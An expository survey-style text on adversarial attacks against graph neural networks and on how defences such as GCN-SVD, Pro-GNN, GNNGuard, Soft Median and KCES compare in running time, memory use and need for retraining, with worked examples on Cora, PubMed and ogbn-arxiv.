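# Time, memory and retraining as criteria for judging adversarial defences in graph learning

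## Graph learning, attacks on graphs and the defences compared

Graph learning is machine learning on data whose items are connected, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange money or proteins that interact. Its standard tool is the graph neural network (GNN), a model that classifies each item, or node, by combining its own features with those of its neighbours. Because every prediction depends on the connections, an attacker who adds or deletes a few of them can change what the model predicts. An adversarial defence is a change to the data, the training or the model that keeps more predictions correct under such an attack.

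Defences take running time and memory, and many of them need a new training run. The benefit to weigh against these demands is the robustness gain, which is the accuracy under attack with the defence minus the accuracy under the same attack without it. Researchers have published dozens of defences that differ in both their demands and their robustness gain. Comparing them requires some knowledge of what the models compute, what attackers may do and where each kind of defence acts.

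### Classifying papers by their citations

Most of the comparisons use one task, node classification on a citation graph. Each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Every paper has a feature vector that records the words in it, and a few papers also have a known topic label. The model predicts the missing labels. The unlabelled papers and their citations are available during training, a setting called transductive.

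Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which still serves as the usual undefended baseline. One GCN layer replaces the vector hᵢ of node i by

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼ W / √(dᵢ dⱼ) ),

where the sum runs over node i itself and all its neighbours, dᵢ is the number of neighbours of i plus one, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The layer is a weighted average of the neighbourhood followed by a learned transformation. Stacking layers widens the view: after k rounds, as Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, puts it, a node has taken in information from its k-hop neighbourhood. Kipf and Welling used two layers.

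A graph of five papers is enough to show the weakness. A single number summarises the words in each paper, positive for database research vocabulary and negative for neural network vocabulary. We set W to 1, leave out σ, and read each paper's topic from the sign of the result. The original citations are A–B, B–C and D–E, and an attacker adds a false citation, C–D.

| Paper | Feature | Score before | Score after adding C–D |
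|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.345 | −0.067 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.900 | −0.593 |
| E | −0.8 | −0.900 | −0.808 |

Before the attack, paper C has one neighbour and a score of 0.2/2 + 0.6/√6 = 0.345, so the model labels it a database paper. With the extra edge, C, B and D each have d = 3, and C's score becomes (0.2 + 0.6 − 1.0)/3 = −0.067. The model now labels C a neural networks paper, although its text is unchanged, and the other four papers keep their labels. Deleting C's one true citation would have done less harm, because C's score would then have depended only on its own text and been 0.2.

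The same thing happens on real data. *GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) describes a GNN that correctly assigned a paper on peer-to-peer networks to internet technology with a confidence of 0.536. Zhang and Zitnik then added four fake citations to papers on artificial intelligence and retrained the model, which assigned the paper to artificial intelligence.

### The graphs

Research on defences often uses three citation graphs, Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. The table gives their sizes and the accuracy of a GCN and of a network that uses only the papers' features, without the citations. The figures for Cora and PubMed come from Kipf and Welling, and those for ogbn-arxiv come from *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020).

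| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Topics | Features per node | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 71.7% | 55.5% |

The last two columns give a rough idea of how much accuracy an attack on the edges could remove. Citations add 26 percentage points of accuracy on Cora and fewer than 8 on PubMed. A model that relies heavily on its edges can lose more accuracy to false ones, and a strong enough attack can make a GNN less accurate than a model that ignores the graph.

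The graphs also differ in size, number of labels and how training and test data are split, all of which affect a comparison. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, which makes 140 labels on Cora and 60 on PubMed. On ogbn-arxiv the model trains on papers up to 2017 and predicts the topics of those from 2019 onwards, so it has about 90,000 labels but must cope with drift over time. Hu and colleagues also complained that Cora and PubMed are far smaller than the graphs in real applications, and that most models developed on them do not scale. On a graph of 2,708 nodes, such as Cora, a very inefficient defence can go unnoticed.

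Published edge counts for the same graph can differ. *TAGLAS* (2024), a collection of graph datasets, lists PubMed with 88,648 edges, almost twice the usual number, presumably because it counts each link once in each direction. If an attacker may change 5% of the edges, that is about 2,200 links by the usual count and about 4,400 by the *TAGLAS* count. Dataset names can also be misleading, since "Cora ML", which several robustness papers use, is a different extract from the one called "Cora" and has about 2,800 nodes. Zhang and Zitnik's results for ogbn-arxiv come from only part of the graph, with 20% of the nodes and 6% of the edges according to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021).

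### What an attacker may do

The relevant attacks are structural. The attacker adds or removes edges to make the model misclassify nodes, but does not change the features. The timing of the change and its maximum allowed size define most of the threat model.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered version. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph and then, with its weights fixed, makes predictions on the altered one. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is the more natural threat for transductive tasks, where the model learns from the same graph it has to classify. A defence that cleans the graph once before training can counter poisoning, but to counter evasion it has to run again on the altered graph, which takes more computation.

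The perturbation budget is the largest number or share of edges the attacker may change. Without one, an attacker could rewire the whole graph. In a global attack, which tries to lower accuracy over all nodes, the budget is usually a percentage of all edges. Zhang and Zitnik allowed 20%, which would be over 1,000 edges on Cora. In a targeted attack on one node, the budget may equal the number of that node's neighbours or be smaller. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) gave attackers a single edge per target on Cora, and six published attacks still made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 33% of the chosen nodes.

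The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes changes to the graph against another model, often a plain GCN, and then applies them to the defended one. This takes little computation, because the same altered graph can be used to test any number of defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the changes with full knowledge of the defence. For instance, if the defence deletes citations between papers with no words in common, an adaptive attacker uses the budget only for harmful citations that the filter will keep. Measured robustness can fall a good deal under an adaptive attack, so a gain means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack was used to measure it.

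Four attacks appear repeatedly, and all of them are difficult because there are so many possible changes to the graph. An attacker could connect or disconnect about 3.7 million pairs of nodes in Cora and about 14.3 billion in ogbn-arxiv.

Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, attacks one chosen node. It scores candidate changes on a simplified, linear GCN in place of the real model, and allows only changes that keep the graph's distribution of node degrees natural-looking. It can edit the target's own edges or only those of other nodes.

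*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces Metattack, a global poisoning attack. Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, differentiates the final error back through all the training steps, and repeatedly flips the single edge with the highest score.

The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gives every possible edge flip a value between 0 and 1. It adjusts all the values together by gradient steps, brings them back within the budget after each step, and finally samples the actual flips using the values as probabilities.

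PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), from Geisler and colleagues, works like PGD but considers only a random block of node pairs at a time. It repeatedly keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others with new ones. This makes global attacks possible on graphs where PGD would have to store a value for each of several billion pairs.

### Four families of defence

Geisler and colleagues sort defences by whether they change the preprocessing, the training procedure or the architecture. To compare time, memory and retraining, it helps to treat methods that learn a new graph as a fourth group, because their computational demands are of a different kind.

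**Removing suspicious edges.** GCN-Jaccard, from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), is based on the observation that attackers tend to connect nodes with dissimilar features. For each edge in a citation graph, it divides the number of words the two papers share by the number of words that occur in either, and deletes the edge if the ratio is too low. An ordinary GCN then trains on what remains. The false citation C–D in the five-paper example is the sort of edge this method is designed to remove. The defence adds only one pass over the existing edges before training, and the GCN may run slightly faster afterwards because it has fewer edges to process. The method needs node features, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out, and it will also delete genuine citations between papers with different vocabularies.

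GCN-SVD, which Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues presented in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), works on the adjacency matrix, the table of zeros and ones that records which nodes are joined by an edge. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance. Nettack's changes show up mainly in the less important patterns, so GCN-SVD keeps the r most important ones and discards the rest. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) reports that Metattack's changes also show up mainly in the less important patterns.

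This defence also preprocesses the graph, but it adds computation after that step. The original matrix is almost entirely zeros, which software can skip. The reconstructed matrix is dense, with a nonzero number in nearly every cell, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes the GCN as receiving it in that form. Each layer then has to multiply by a dense matrix, both in training and at every prediction.

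**Learning a new graph during training.** Pro-GNN, from *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns the adjacency matrix together with the GNN's weights, rather than fixing a cleaned graph before training. The training objective favours correct classification and a graph that stays close to the supplied one, has few edges and low rank, and connects nodes with similar features. Training alternates between updating the graph and updating the weights.

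Almost all the computation happens during training, where every round updates the entire matrix. The paper tested whether joint learning justifies this computation by comparing it on Cora with a two-stage variant that first cleans the graph and then trains. With 5% of edges perturbed, joint learning reached 82.3% accuracy and the two-stage variant 73.7%. At 15% the difference had shrunk to one point, and at 25% the two-stage variant was ahead by less than the spread between runs. Training times also don't reflect the work of adding new nodes. The learned matrix has one row for each node present during training, so a new node, such as a newly published paper, is missing from it until someone extends the graph or trains again.

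**Changing how neighbours are combined.** A GCN takes a weighted average of its neighbours, which a single extreme value can shift a long way. The defences in this family replace the averaging step and leave the graph unchanged.

At every layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of the two nodes joined by each edge. It scales these similarities within each neighbourhood to obtain weights, cuts edges that fall below a threshold, and blends the result with the previous layer's weights so that the graph does not change too abruptly. GCN-Jaccard, by contrast, scores each edge only once, using the raw features.

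*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces RobustGCN, which represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of the plain vector used in a GCN. An attack is meant to show up as unusually high variance, so the model gives less weight to neighbours with high variance.

The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues has the most explicit statistical reasoning. It takes the median of the neighbours' vectors in each dimension and gives neighbour v a weight proportional to exp(−cᵥ/(T√k)), where cᵥ is the distance of v from that median, k is the number of dimensions and T is an adjustable temperature. After the attack on paper C, the values to combine are 0.2, 0.6 and −1.0. Their median is 0.2, and their distances from it are 0, 0.4 and 1.2. With T = 0.5, the weights are 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06 and the combined value is about 0.25,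 so C is still classified as a database paper. A very large T makes the weights equal and gives the plain average of −0.067. Corrupting fewer than half of the inputs cannot move the Soft Median arbitrarily far. Geisler and colleagues add that this does not prove robustness against an adversary, who only needs to push a node across the nearest boundary.

RUNG, from *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), treats combining neighbours as a robust estimation problem and recalculates the edge weights at each layer. The more two connected nodes differ, the less weight their edge gets, and beyond a set difference the weight is zero.

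All four methods add computation inside the layer, so the model repeats it on every training pass and every prediction. Some versions also add a preprocessing step. For example, one form of the Soft Median defence first spreads each node's connections over a wider neighbourhood.

**Adversarial training** changes how a GNN is trained, but not the graph or the architecture. Xu and colleagues treated training as a min–max problem, looking for the weights with the lowest error under the most harmful attack the budget allows against them. At each step, PGD alters the edges to attack the current weights, and training then updates the weights to reduce the error on the altered graph. They reported better robustness against several attacks with no loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on the unattacked graph).

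Adversarial training produces an ordinary GNN that needs no extra computation to make predictions. The training itself takes much more computation, since an attack of twenty gradient steps inside each training step means roughly twenty extra passes through the model. Geisler and colleagues noted that their own attacks would suit adversarial training well, but left it to future work because of the overhead.

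### Which defence is better, and for whom

The two edge-removal methods, GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD, show why defences cannot be judged by accuracy alone. Geisler and colleagues tested both with the same GCN on Cora ML, using a PR-BCD transfer attack with a budget of 10% of the edges. Under attack, the undefended GCN had an accuracy of 64.5%, which GCN-Jaccard raised to 66.7% and GCN-SVD to 72.4%. On the clean graph, GCN-Jaccard lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and GCN-SVD by nearly five. GCN-SVD also needs more computation than GCN-Jaccard because every later step has to use a dense matrix.

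A researcher with a graph the size of Cora, on which Kipf and Welling trained a GCN in four seconds, can accept almost any of these demands on time, memory and retraining. A company that classifies new accounts all day on a graph of millions of nodes will mind a little extra time per prediction more than a night of training. An operator who has a trained model but no means of retraining it cannot use Pro-GNN or adversarial training, however well they score. When two defences differ in both robustness and the resources they need, which one is better can therefore depend on who is using it.

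## Worst-case time complexity

The time a defence takes on Cora depends on the size of the graph, the machine and the code, so a company with a graph of millions of accounts learns little from it. Complexity analysis counts basic operations, such as multiplications, and describes how the count grows with the size of the input, regardless of the machine and most details of the code.

### Big-O notation and two worst cases

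Let T(n) be the largest number of operations that an algorithm performs on any input of size n. This is a worst-case measure, so a single slow graph can determine T(n) even if the algorithm is faster on every other graph of that size. T(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants C and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, 3n² + 100n is O(n²) because it is at most 4n² for every n ≥ 100.

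The constant C can be any size, so 10n² and 10,000n² are both O(n²). The notation also gives only an upper bound. An algorithm that performs n operations is O(n), and calling it O(n³) is unhelpful but still correct.

Researchers usually write time bounds for graph methods in terms of N nodes, E edges and F features per node, but they do not always include the same variables. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives O(E) for GCN-Jaccard and O(e·E) for GNNGuard, where e is the length of a node's vector. Both methods compare two vectors at every edge, and the first bound looks better mainly because it treats the length of the vectors as a constant.

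Robustness also has a worst case, which is the lowest accuracy over all the altered graphs that the perturbation budget allows. The evidence for it is weaker than for worst-case running time, because a time bound is proved for every graph, while an attack such as Metattack produces only one altered graph. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the accuracy measured on that graph. The two worst cases also need not occur on the same graph, and a defence with a good time bound can still fail against an adaptive attack.

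### How KCES scores an edge

*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two very different time bounds for the same defence, KCES. Like GCN-Jaccard, KCES deletes suspicious edges before an ordinary GNN trains on the remaining graph, but it needs much more computation to find them.

KCES first averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN layer does but without learned weights, and scales each resulting vector to length 1. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the nodes into groups, and the group numbers serve as provisional labels y. Next, KCES fills a table H with one entry for every pair of nodes. If the two vectors have cosine similarity s, the entry is

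s(π − arccos s) / (2π),

which is 0 for unrelated nodes and 0.5 for identical ones. From the table and the labels it computes the graph kernel complexity,

GKC = 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / N.

This number is low when similar nodes have the same label. For two nodes with a similarity of 0.5, the complexity is 3 if both labels are 1, and 6 if one label is 1 and the other is −1. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a simplified two-layer GNN and the true labels, the test error is at most √GKC plus a term that shrinks as the graph grows.

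KCES scores each edge by the absolute change in GKC when that edge is removed, then deletes a chosen share of the highest-scoring edges. A false citation between a database paper and a neural networks paper makes their averaged vectors more alike although their labels differ, so removing it should change the complexity noticeably. The score does not show whether an edge raised or lowered the complexity, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring edges in a clean graph are not necessarily harmful.

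### The two bounds for KCES

In the worst case, KCES takes time

O(RE(N²F + M²F + M³)).

M is the number of nodes sampled for the table H, up to a constant that depends on the number of classes, and R is the number of times KCES repeats that sampling. The factor E is there because the work inside the brackets is repeated for each edge. N²F matches the averaging step if the program multiplies a full N-by-N table of connections by the N-by-F table of features. Filling H takes M²F multiplications, F for each of its M² entries, and M³ is the usual count for inverting an M-by-M matrix.

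PubMed has 19,717 nodes, 44,338 edges and 500 features, so E·N²·F is about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per repetition. A processor that completes ten trillion useful operations per second would need about 14 minutes. The M³ term is larger than N²F only if the sample exceeds about 5,800 nodes. Without sampling, inverting the full table for every edge would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or more than nine hours on the same processor.

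Most of this work is unnecessary. Deleting an edge changes the number of neighbours of only two nodes, and the averaged vectors of only those two and their immediate neighbours. KCES therefore works on a neighbourhood of L nodes around each edge, which gives the practical bound

O(R(EF + E(L²F + L²))).

The EF term comes from the averaging step, which uses software that skips zeros and so processes one vector of F numbers per edge. The L²F term comes from filling the table for the neighbourhood. The final term is L² rather than cubic because KCES adjusts an existing inverse instead of computing a new one.

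If L is 50, E·L²·F on PubMed is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, some 155,000 times fewer than before, and the same processor would finish in about six milliseconds. Jia and colleagues shorten the bound further to O(R(EF + EL²)) by treating the number of features as fixed, which on PubMed omits a factor of 500 from the largest term.

The practical bound probably also applies to a slightly different calculation. Every entry of an inverse matrix depends on the whole matrix, so a complexity computed from 50 nodes generally only approximates the one computed from all 19,717. The proof about test error concerns the full complexity with true labels, but the accuracy results come from the faster program, which took 6.4 seconds to run on PubMed, including training the GCN.

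### When one node has thousands of neighbours

The saving depends on L being much smaller than N, which does not hold for every graph. In a star, where every edge joins the same central node to one other, the neighbourhood of each edge is the entire graph, so L equals N and the practical bound becomes R·E·N²·F, the first term of the worst-case bound.

Many real graphs, though not stars, contain a few nodes with far more connections than the rest. A node with k neighbours has k edges, each with a neighbourhood of at least k nodes, and so accounts for at least k³·F operations. A PubMed paper with 1,000 citations would require 5 × 10¹¹ operations, about nine times the earlier estimate for the whole graph.

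With a budget of 10% of PubMed's edges, an attacker could create such a node by attaching 4,433 papers to one other paper. Processing that paper's edges would take about 4.4 × 10¹³ operations, nearly 800 times the estimate for the whole graph at L = 50. The ten-trillion-operation processor would still finish in about four seconds. On ogbn-arxiv, however, the same 10% budget allows more than 116,000 edges. Because the work grows with the cube of the number of edges at the central node, KCES would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or more than five and a half hours. If the neighbourhoods reach two steps from each edge, many of the original edges would also become slow to process.

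Security researchers call this an algorithmic complexity attack. Jia and colleagues tested no attacks of this kind. Such an attack would probably not lower accuracy much. Since a GCN gives less weight to well-connected neighbours, a node with thousands of connections has little influence on any of them. The attack would also be easy to notice. A defender can cap L by sampling neighbours, which limits the time but makes the scores more approximate.

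The same assumption appears in the analysis of attacks. Zügner and colleagues argue that Nettack scales by assuming that the target's neighbourhood is much smaller than N. In this case, a highly connected target slows the attacker.

### The bounds for GNNGuard, RGMoE and CSGNN

GNNGuard has no comparable weak point, because its running time grows linearly with the number of edges, E. Zhang and Zitnik give O(D·E) for computing the similarities in a layer whose vectors have length D, and O(E) for blending the weights with those of the previous layer. An attacker who adds 10% more edges therefore adds about 10% more work, wherever the edges go. Zhang and Zitnik describe D as far smaller than E, which is true of the hidden layers. But the first layer compares the raw features, and on Cora D is then about a quarter of E.

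*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) introduces RGMoE, which trains many GNNs, called experts, and a router that selects K of them for each node. The aim is for some experts to depend on neighbours the attacker has not touched. The selected experts take O(ℓ·h·N·d·K) time, where ℓ is the number of layers, h the length of the hidden vectors and d the average number of neighbours. Since N·d is twice the number of edges, this too is linear in E. During training, a term that keeps the experts different compares them in pairs and adds O(ℓ·N·d·K²).

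Feng and colleagues used up to 48 experts and selected one sixth of them, so a prediction takes roughly nine GNN passes, eight for the experts and one for the router. Training the router also compares the predictions of all 48 experts. The stated O(N) per expert covers this comparison, but apparently not running the 40 experts that an ordinary pass would skip.

*Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023) introduced CSGNN, which updates both the node vectors and the table of connections at every layer. Both updates follow equations designed to shrink the effect of small changes in the input. For vectors of length c, CSGNN's time complexity is O(ℓ(N·c² + E·c + 9N²)), where 9 is the number of learned parameters in each update of the table. With c = 64, as in the paper's timing test, the 9N² term makes up about 85% of the total on Cora and almost 98% on PubMed.

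ogbn-arxiv has 26 times as many edges (E) as PubMed and 8.6 times as many nodes (N), so an N² term grows by a factor of 74 and an N³ term by about 630. The table applies these factors to the largest term of each bound and holds everything except N and E fixed. The cubic bound for GCN-SVD comes from *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*.

| Defence | Largest term | Growth, PubMed to ogbn-arxiv | When the work occurs |
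|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | D·E | 26 times | every training pass and prediction |
| RGMoE | ℓ·h·E·K | 26 times | every training pass and prediction |
| KCES, small neighbourhoods | R·E·L²·F | 26 times | once per graph |
| CSGNN | ℓ·9N² | 74 times | every training pass and prediction |
| GCN-SVD, preprocessing | N³ | 630 times | once per graph |

Holding the other quantities fixed understates the growth in some rows and overstates it in others. Papers in ogbn-arxiv have 128 features instead of 500, so E·F grows by a factor of less than 7. But the average paper has about 14 neighbours instead of 4.5, which makes the neighbourhoods in KCES larger. If L grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, L² grows by a factor of 9 and the work of KCES by a factor of about 63, even with the shorter feature vectors, which puts KCES closer to the quadratic row than to the linear ones.

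### Whether the better bound marks the cheaper defence

Researchers often cite a bound as evidence that their defence needs little computation. Feng and colleagues, for example, contrast RGMoE with Pro-GNN and other methods that need O(N²) operations. This argument holds for large enough graphs, because a linear number of operations is eventually smaller than a quadratic one whatever the constants, but it often fails for the graphs used in published comparisons.

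GCN-SVD has the worst bound in the table. GPR-GAE, from *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), trains a network to recognise and remove false edges, and its bound for cleaning a graph is linear in the number of edges. On PubMed, however, Jia and colleagues measured 6.6 seconds for GCN-SVD, including training the GCN, and 24.6 seconds for GPR-GAE.

This is partly because N³ is the count for a complete singular value decomposition, while GCN-SVD needs only the r most important patterns. *GARNET* (2022) gives O(r·E) for a closely related calculation, finding r leading patterns of a sparse graph. The cubic bound is correct, but a sensible program needs far fewer operations. Even the full N³ is only 7.7 × 10¹² operations on PubMed, which would take the processor assumed above less than a second. GPR-GAE's bound is linear, but it contains the square of the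 vector length and does not count the training of the extra network.

Two defences with the same exponent can also have very different running times. CSGNN and Pro-GNN are both quadratic by their stated bounds, but Eliasof and colleagues measured 9.24 milliseconds per training epoch on Cora for CSGNN and 1,681 for Pro-GNN, about 180 times as long. CSGNN updates the table of connections with a fixed formula, while Pro-GNN's low-rank requirement needs a matrix decomposition at each update, which the quadratic bound appears to leave out. Pro-GNN is faster at prediction time, when it uses the graph it has already learned and takes 1.01 milliseconds, against 5.96 for CSGNN.

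The number of repetitions has the opposite effect on GNNGuard, which does little work per pass but does it at every pass. With hidden vectors of length 32, computing similarities in two layers on PubMed takes about 2.4 × 10⁷ operations, or 4.7 × 10⁹ over 200 training epochs. That is still less than a tenth of the estimate for one repetition of KCES. Yet Jia and colleagues found KCES much faster than GNNGuard, which took 415 seconds, although Ngo and colleagues trained GNNGuard on PubMed in 4.4 seconds.

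A worst-case bound cannot explain a hundredfold difference between two runs of one algorithm on one graph, but the code might. A program that computes similarities between all pairs of nodes, instead of only those joined by an edge, calculates nearly 8,800 entries on PubMed for every one it needs. Its running time is quadratic in N, whatever bound the paper states. However, graphics processors multiply dense matrices very efficiently and handle scattered edges less well, so a dense program may run faster on a small graph despite doing many more operations.

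The constant factors that big-O notation ignores can also be what makes a defence robust. If K is treated as a constant, RGMoE has the same time complexity with 12 experts as with 48, linear in the number of edges. But the larger version selects eight experts per node instead of two, which multiplies the experts' work by four and the pairwise comparisons by sixteen. Feng and colleagues tested both sizes against DPGBA, a backdoor attack that plants a pattern in the training graph and later uses it to force a chosen prediction. The attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv with 12 experts, and almost never with 48.

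### What a bound adds to a timing

Measured training time tends to grow more slowly than a bound linear in edges would suggest. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives training times for a GCN, RobustGCN and three other models, with the same architectures and numbers of iterations. From PubMed to ogbn-arxiv, the number of edges rises 26-fold, but the GCN's time rose from 5.9 to 77.8 seconds, a factor of 13, and RobustGCN's from 14.5 to 161.6 seconds, a factor of 11. Across all five models the factor lay between 9 and 21. The shorter feature vectors of ogbn-arxiv explain some of the difference, and fixed overheads probably explain more. From Cora to PubMed, the number of edges rises eightfold, but the GCN's time only doubled. Timings on Cora and PubMed alone would have suggested much slower growth than the GCN showed from PubMed to ogbn-arxiv.

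A worst-case bound is most useful when the graph is likely to change, because it identifies which quantity will determine the running time. A timing describes only one graph on one machine. The running times of GNNGuard and RGMoE grow with the number of edges, so they are a concern for a user who expects many new connections among the same accounts. For CSGNN, the number of accounts matters much more. A bound also covers graphs that nobody has tried, including those an attacker might build. Timings of KCES on ordinary citation graphs don't reveal that it can be slow on graphs with highly connected nodes, but the L² in its bound does.

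A bound and a measured running time allow a rough forecast of the time needed on a larger graph. Jia and colleagues measured 7,340 seconds for Pro-GNN on PubMed. On the same machine, ogbn-arxiv would take about six days if Pro-GNN's time is quadratic in the number of nodes, or nearly eight weeks if the matrix decompositions make it cubic. When Jia and colleagues tried Pro-GNN on ogbn-arxiv, it ran out of memory.

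## Memory use

Because Pro-GNN failed on ogbn-arxiv, its forecast running time of six days to eight weeks remains untested. A user can wait for a slow program to finish, but a program that requests more memory than the machine has stops with an error, shown in the results table as "OOM" (out of memory). Memory therefore acts as a threshold. On a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, a defence that needs 79 GB runs as well as one that needs 5 GB, while one that needs 81 GB produces no result.

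### Dense and sparse storage

A dense adjacency matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, so a graph with N nodes takes 4N² bytes at four bytes per entry, the usual size in machine learning. A sparse edge list stores only the edges that exist. It takes 20 bytes per edge, with eight for each of the two node numbers and four for a weight.

| Graph | Dense matrix | Sparse edge list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
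| Cora | 29 MB | 0.11 MB | 270 |
| PubMed | 1.56 GB | 0.89 MB | 1,750 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 114.7 GB | 23.3 MB | 4,900 |

Geisler and colleagues give 1.77 MB for the PubMed list because they store each link in both directions. This doubling is small compared with the gap between the columns, which widens for larger graphs because N² grows faster than the number of edges. On Cora, a dense matrix fits on any graphics card, so a researcher may never notice that the code stores the graph that way.

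An 11 GB card, the size Geisler and colleagues used for most of their experiments, can hold one dense matrix for about 52,000 nodes. An 80 GB card has seven times the memory but can hold a matrix for less than three times as many nodes, about 141,000, which is still fewer than ogbn-arxiv has.

### Copies, gradients and peak memory

Attacking a dense adjacency matrix usually takes more memory than a single copy of it. Geisler and colleagues put the memory needed to attack PubMed's dense matrix at around 20 GB, about 13 times the size of the matrix. The attack needs gradients, which show how the error changes with each entry. To compute them, the program works backwards through the calculation, using intermediate results that it saved on the way forward. In PGD these include the table of possible flips, the altered matrix and the version scaled by the nodes' degrees. Each has N² entries, and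 so do their gradients. A defence that learns the whole adjacency matrix, as Pro-GNN does, also needs several times the matrix's memory for the same reason. At 13 copies, an 11 GB card can handle about 14,500 nodes, fewer than PubMed has.

Whether a program fits in memory depends on its peak use, the most it uses at any moment. A program that builds a large table, keeps a few entries and deletes the rest can have low average use and still run out of memory while the table exists. It also matters whether the table is in main memory or GPU memory. A server's main memory is often several times larger than its GPU's, but computation there is usually much slower. "OOM" (out of memory) can mean that either one ran out.

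Peak memory use is normally higher in training than in prediction, even with a sparse graph. The edge list of ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, takes 2.5 GB, but Geisler and colleagues needed almost 30 GB to train a three-layer GCN on it. Training must keep the output of every layer for the backward pass, whereas prediction can discard each output once the next layer has used it. An operator can therefore sometimes train a defended model on a rented graphics card and run it on a smaller one. This is little help for GCN-SVD in its usual form, because every prediction also needs the dense matrix.

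### From Soft Medoid to Soft Median

Memory can also grow with the size of each neighbourhood. Soft Medoid, the predecessor of Soft Median, weights each neighbour by its total distance to all the others, so it needs the distance between every pair. In Geisler and colleagues' set-up, preprocessing leaves each node with up to 64 neighbours, so a layer needs up to 4,096 distances per node. For ogbn-arxiv, these take 2.8 GB per layer, before any copies for gradients. Soft Median computes only the distance from each neighbour to the median, so it needs up to 64 distances per node and 43 MB per layer.

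The saving reduced robustness only slightly in the original tests. Under a PR-BCD transfer attack on Cora ML, accuracy was 76.1% for Soft Medoid, 75.2% for Soft Median and 64.5% for a plain GCN. On larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues still had to shrink the Soft Medoid model to fit ogbn-arxiv in the graphics card's memory, and the Soft Median model to fit ogbn-products. A memory limit can therefore lower a defence's accuracy even when the results table has no "OOM" entry.

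Later results for Soft Median are mixed. Geisler and colleagues' own adaptive version of the attack cut Soft Median's robustness gain on Cora ML from 10.7 points to 5.5. Lee and Park tested it again in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced GPR-GAE. Under an adaptive attack on Cora with a 25% budget, Soft Median kept 60.0% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for a GCN. On ogbn-arxiv, where the memory saving matters most, a transfer attack with the same budget left Soft Median at 44.4% and a GCN at 43.1%.

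The temperature T may explain part of this. Lee and Park set it to 0.2 on the smaller graphs and 5 on ogbn-arxiv, following Geisler and colleagues, who found that higher values work better on larger graphs. A high T brings the Soft Median close to a plain average. In the five-paper example, T = 5 would give paper C a score of −0.01, and the model would mislabel it again. Vectors in a real model have a different scale, so the example only suggests what happens on ogbn-arxiv.

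### Two results for GCN-SVD on ogbn-arxiv

Lee and Park report that GCN-SVD ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv, on a card with 80 GB. Jia and colleagues list accuracies for it on the same graph both with and without an attack, which suggests that the program did run for them. Their accuracy without an attack is 58.62%, about nine points below a plain GCN. This is believable for a graph reduced to its leading patterns, since a network that doesn't use the citations reaches 55.5%. But they also report 58.62% for KCES under attack, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

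GCN-SVD's decomposition needs only the r leading patterns. With r = 50, as in Geisler and colleagues' tests, the program stores two tables with 50 numbers per node, and each takes 34 MB on ogbn-arxiv. A complete decomposition would need far more memory because, as *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) points out, it turns one sparse matrix into three dense ones. Two of these would take 115 GB each on the same graph. *GUARD* (2022), which proposes a different defence, attributes GCN-SVD's trouble with large graphs to a decomposition that typically takes O(N³) time, which would explain a long wait but not a memory error.

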